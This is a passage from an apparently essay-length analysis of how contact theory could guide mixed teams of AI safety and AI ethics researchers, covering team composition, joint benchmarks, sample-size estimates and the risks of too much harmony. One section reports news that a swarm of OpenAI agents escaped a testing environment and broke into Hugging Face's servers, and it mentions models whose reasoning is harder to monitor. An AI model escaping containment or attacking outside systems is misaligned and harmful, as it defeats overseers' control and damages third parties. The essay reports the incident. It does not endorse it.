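A company can still give both fields equal standing within the team, even if they are unequal elsewhere. In the running example of a team that evaluates a model for officials who decide benefit claims, the company could appoint one leader from each field, require both to approve the scoring guide, and set aside the money for interviews with claimants at the start, so that nobody cuts them later. In the Mexican experiment, the advantage of equal status appeared only after three weeks, so a manager shouldn't skip these steps just because everyone seems happy in the first month.

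Equal numbers are not the same as equal status, and an even split may not be best for a team. In the West Bengal camp, Hindus on teams that were half Muslim became less willing to play with Muslim strangers than Hindus on teams that were one-fifth Muslim. Lowe describes two natural experiments with a similar result. In an Indonesian resettlement programme, people integrated better in communities with many small ethnic groups than in those with a few large ones. In German schools, native pupils favoured their own group most when about half of their peers were immigrants.

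Two equal blocks may make it easy to think of "us" and "them". If so, a team of twelve might do better with four safety researchers, four ethics researchers, and four people from law, philosophy or the benefits office. This is a guess, since findings about pupils and villagers may not apply well to researchers, but the change would be easy to try.

### Common goals

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe seven kinds of risk that AI safety and AI ethics researchers both study, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, poor records of where data came from, and malicious use. But the two groups often have different goals when they study the same risk. When ethics researchers study explanations, they often ask whether a rejected applicant can act on the explanation. Safety researchers more often want to monitor and control the system. On governance, ethics researchers mainly want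 to establish who is liable for harm, while safety researchers care more about technical reliability.

A manager who told the team to "work on transparency" could end up with two separate projects. A better assignment would be a product that is finished only when it meets the needs of both fields, such as an explanation that a claimant can use in an appeal and an engineer can use to find the fault.

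Roytburg and Miller propose a similar approach for benchmarks, with a test that a model passes only if it both resists jailbreaking and treats different groups fairly. Suppose the benefits model must block 95% of attempts to extract other people's records, and its rate of wrongly refusing questions from second-language speakers must be no more than one percentage point above its rate for others. Its developers could easily meet the first target by having it refuse anything oddly phrased, but then it would probably fail the second. Because the model must meet both targets, neither the safety researchers nor the ethics researchers could declare success alone.

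Rivalry over money and attention works against common goals. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define the divide between the fields as a struggle over scarce resources, including funding and public awareness. A team can't end that struggle, but it can keep it out of its own work. In the cricket leagues Lowe studied, rivalry between teams seemed to do more harm than rivalry within them. The company should therefore guarantee the budget for the length of the project before it starts, because researchers who have to compete for money may start to behave like two teams.

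The two fields could also apply for money together. Roytburg and Miller note that both complain of too little investment in making AI harmless, so both would gain from winning a joint grant, and each would have a reason to want the other to look good. The distraction argument would remain, because someone would still have to divide the grant.

### Cooperation

The evidence favours a joint project over adjacent desks, at least for changing what people think of each other. Only constant coordination improved Hindus' attitudes in the bakery. The moves at Jussieu show that sharing a building can lead to joint papers after a couple of years, which may be enough for some managers.

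The Florida canvassing experiment suggests that team members should discuss their disagreements as well as work together. Lowe reports a similar result from the Lebanese programme for adolescents, where lessons in empathy improved attitudes and behaviour more than mixing the classes did. If a safety researcher spent an hour explaining why she worries about extinction, and an ethics researcher explained what happened to the claimants he interviewed, that hour might achieve more than a month of sharing a code repository. A team can do both, and the shared work gives people a reason to listen to each other.

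Conversations within each field may matter too. Lowe describes an experiment in Chennai, India, in which people were 32% less likely to hire a transgender worker than another worker for a grocery delivery. When participants first discussed the decision with two neighbours, the discrimination disappeared, because most of what people said was favourable to transgender workers. The neighbours belonged to the participants' own group, so the discussions did not involve contact with an outgroup.

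For a mixed AI team, this suggests sending members back to their own field's meetings to describe the project. A safety researcher who tells other safety researchers that the interviews exposed a flaw in her test may persuade them more easily than an ethics researcher could. Psychologists call a related idea the extended contact effect, in which knowing that someone in your group has a close friend in the other group improves your attitude toward that group. But if people at those meetings reward jokes about the other side, the returning researcher may join in or stay quiet.

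### Support from authorities and the OpenAI dismissals

An employer can pay for a mixed team, protect its time and publish its findings, but it can also dismiss people whose work causes trouble. Google's treatment of Gebru and Mitchell made ethics researchers worry about such dismissals, and OpenAI gave safety researchers a similar worry in October 2026.

The dispute followed a serious security failure. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI revealed in July that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. OpenAI later dismissed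 both of them and Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use).

OpenAI says the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company told NPR, for *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that they had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The memo expressed strong agreement with the three researchers' recommendations, which included continued access for outside auditors.

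The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, which was his job, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. He called the dismissals "pretextual". In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also deny leaking a story to the press about models whose reasoning is harder to monitor.

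Wang's case concerned an executive's email. According to the letter, she had received access for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI has not disclosed the specific violations. A company may have legal reasons for silence about former staff, and the three have an obvious interest in their own version. They may have broken the rules, and the rules may also have been unclear, since according to the letter OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation as the work went on.

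In contact theory, support from authorities only helps if people can see it, so the effect on remaining colleagues matters as much as who was right. The letter claims that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". No survey has tested that claim, but it is plausible, because people who don't know what a colleague did wrong can't easily avoid doing the same.

This case matters here because many mixed teams would involve an outside organisation, although it was not a quarrel between safety and ethics researchers. If a company's safety researchers work with ethicists at a university, they will have to decide every week what they may share. When the rules are unclear, the safest choice is to share less, and the ethicists may mistake that caution for contempt. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out how its staff may work with outside safety organisations, which is good advice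 whichever account of the dismissals is correct. A company in a mixed team should also agree in advance that the team can publish results the company dislikes, perhaps after a fixed period for removing security details.

### Predictions and the size of a test

A company could meet all four conditions and still see little change, so it helps to say beforehand what would count as success. If the evidence from other groups carries over, a mixed team with one shared product should show the following:

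- Relations between teammates will improve more than opinions of the other field. This prediction fails if both improve by the same amount, or if neither improves.
- Six months after the project, members' opinions of the other field will have changed by less than 0.25 SD compared with similar researchers on single-field teams.
- The mixed team will be slower at first than a single-field team with the same task, but the gap will narrow over the year. If the gap stays the same or grows, the bakery is a poor guide.
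- Opinions of the other field will improve more among people who share a project than among people who only share an office.
- Members' estimates of the risk of extinction will hardly change because of the contact.

The company should measure members' choices as well as their feelings. In Lowe's collection, effects on outcomes with real consequences were almost 0.1 SD smaller than effects on survey answers, perhaps because it is easy to give a researcher the answer she seems to want. A company could ask members to rank the colleagues they want to work with on their next project and tell them it will use the rankings.

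Testing the predictions about attitudes would require a lot of people. Suppose researchers assign half of the participants to mixed teams and half to single-field teams, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Each half would then need roughly 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² people, or 15.7 / d², where d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

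For Lowe's average effect of 0.08 SD, this gives about 2,450 people in each half, or 4,900 in total. Roytburg and Miller found only 4,564 repeat authors in the two fields combined, and about half of those had already used both vocabularies. Even if all 4,564 took part, the experiment would be too small.

About 85% of the effects behind the 0.08 SD average concern the outgroup as a whole. Effects on outcomes that include the people met were 0.14 to 0.2 SD larger. Adding these figures suggests an effect of about 0.25 SD on outcomes such as how many people from the other field someone would choose to work with again. Detecting an effect of that size takes about 250 people in each half.

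An experiment with teams needs more people because teammates influence each other's answers. If 5% of the variation in answers lies between teams, an experiment with teams of twelve needs 55% more people, or about 390 in each half. Surveying everyone before the project as well as after it would reduce that to about 200 in each half, if people's two sets of answers correlate at 0.7. That means about 34 teams in total, which no single company is likely to provide but several companies and universities could provide together.

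A manager with one mixed team can't learn much from its average score because, with the same correlation of 0.7, the average of twelve people could easily rise or fall by 0.4 SD by chance. The manager would learn more by recording how long each stage took, who changed the design and why, and whether anyone chose to work with the other field again. These records can't prove that contact worked, but the manager could see from them if the ethics researchers never influenced a decision.

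### Whether harmony is the right aim

Some researchers think that better relations between groups can do harm. In *The Irony of Harmony* (2009), the psychologist Tamar Saguy and three colleagues divided students into two groups and let one group decide how to divide course credits between the two. Before the decision, the groups talked either about what they had in common or about their differences. Those who talked about what they had in common liked each other more, and the powerless group expected a fairer share. But the powerful group was no more generous than powerful groups that had talked about differences.

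In a much larger study, Tabea Hässler and colleagues (2020) surveyed 12,997 people in 69 countries. Ethnic majorities and heterosexual people tended to support social change towards equality more if they had more contact with minorities, while ethnic and sexual minorities tended to support it less if they had more contact with the majority. These are correlations, so minority members who had already given up on change might find it easier to make friends with the majority.

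An ethics researcher on a mixed AI team who likes her safety colleagues may stop asking whether the company should sell the benefits model at all. In Saguy's experiment, the students who trusted the other group too much lost their own credits, but if the ethics researcher goes quiet, the harm falls on claimants, who are not on the team and may never learn that she had an objection. The researcher may also sincerely report that the collaboration is going well.

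This is a good reason not to measure success by friendliness alone, but a weaker reason to keep the fields separate. Hässler and colleagues found that one kind of support for change, willingness to work together for equality, was associated with more contact in both advantaged and disadvantaged groups. Saguy's result also came from a conversation confined to common ground, whereas a team can openly discuss its differences and its unequal power. It can also give each member the right to attach a dissent to the final report, and it can invite claimants' organisations to comment before publication, so that criticism doesn't depend entirely on one researcher's willingness to upset her friends.

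A separate objection is that more communication among researchers may make them less likely to reach the right answer. The philosopher Kevin Zollman built computer models in which scientists choose between two methods, see their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, and use whichever method looks better. Communities with fewer connections took longer to settle but were more likely to settle on the better method. Zollman's historical example is the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Most scientists dropped it after an influential study in 1954 failed to find the bacteria, and others did not show that it was right until the 1980s.

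Suppose, for example, that a new way of finding a model's harmful mistakes works 60% of the time and the standard way works 50% of the time, but nobody knows the new method's success rate. Six researchers each try it once, and they will drop it if it works in fewer than half of the trials they know about. If all six share their results, there is an 18% chance that bad luck makes them all drop it. If they work in two groups of three and share results only within each group, the chance that both groups drop it falls to 12%. But there is a 46% chance that exactly one group drops it and goes on using the worse method.

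This fits Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's doubts about merging the two communities. They add that even confrontation can be useful, since it may reveal whose evidence people treat as authoritative.

But Zollman's models provide only limited support for keeping safety and ethics researchers apart. In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed that having fewer connections helps mainly when the problem is hard, for example when the two methods are nearly equal or each scientist has little data. Some questions about AI are hard in these ways, but the two fields often study different questions, and then they aren't testing rival answers.

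Zollman also found that strong initial opinions can preserve diversity just as limited communication can. When a model community had both, its members kept disagreeing indefinitely instead of converging on the truth. Safety and ethics researchers may well be in this position, since they rarely discuss each other's work and some of them hold very firm views about extinction. If so, they would benefit from more communication, on Zollman's account.

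The risk of too much agreement also seems small for a single team. Eight weeks of debate barely narrowed the gap between the sceptics and the worried experts, so a year of shared work is unlikely to make safety and ethics researchers think alike. At Jussieu, long-standing neighbours did come to cite more similar literature, so a company that permanently merged its two departments might lose some independent criticism. It would lose much less by putting twelve people on a joint project for a year and leaving everyone else where they are.
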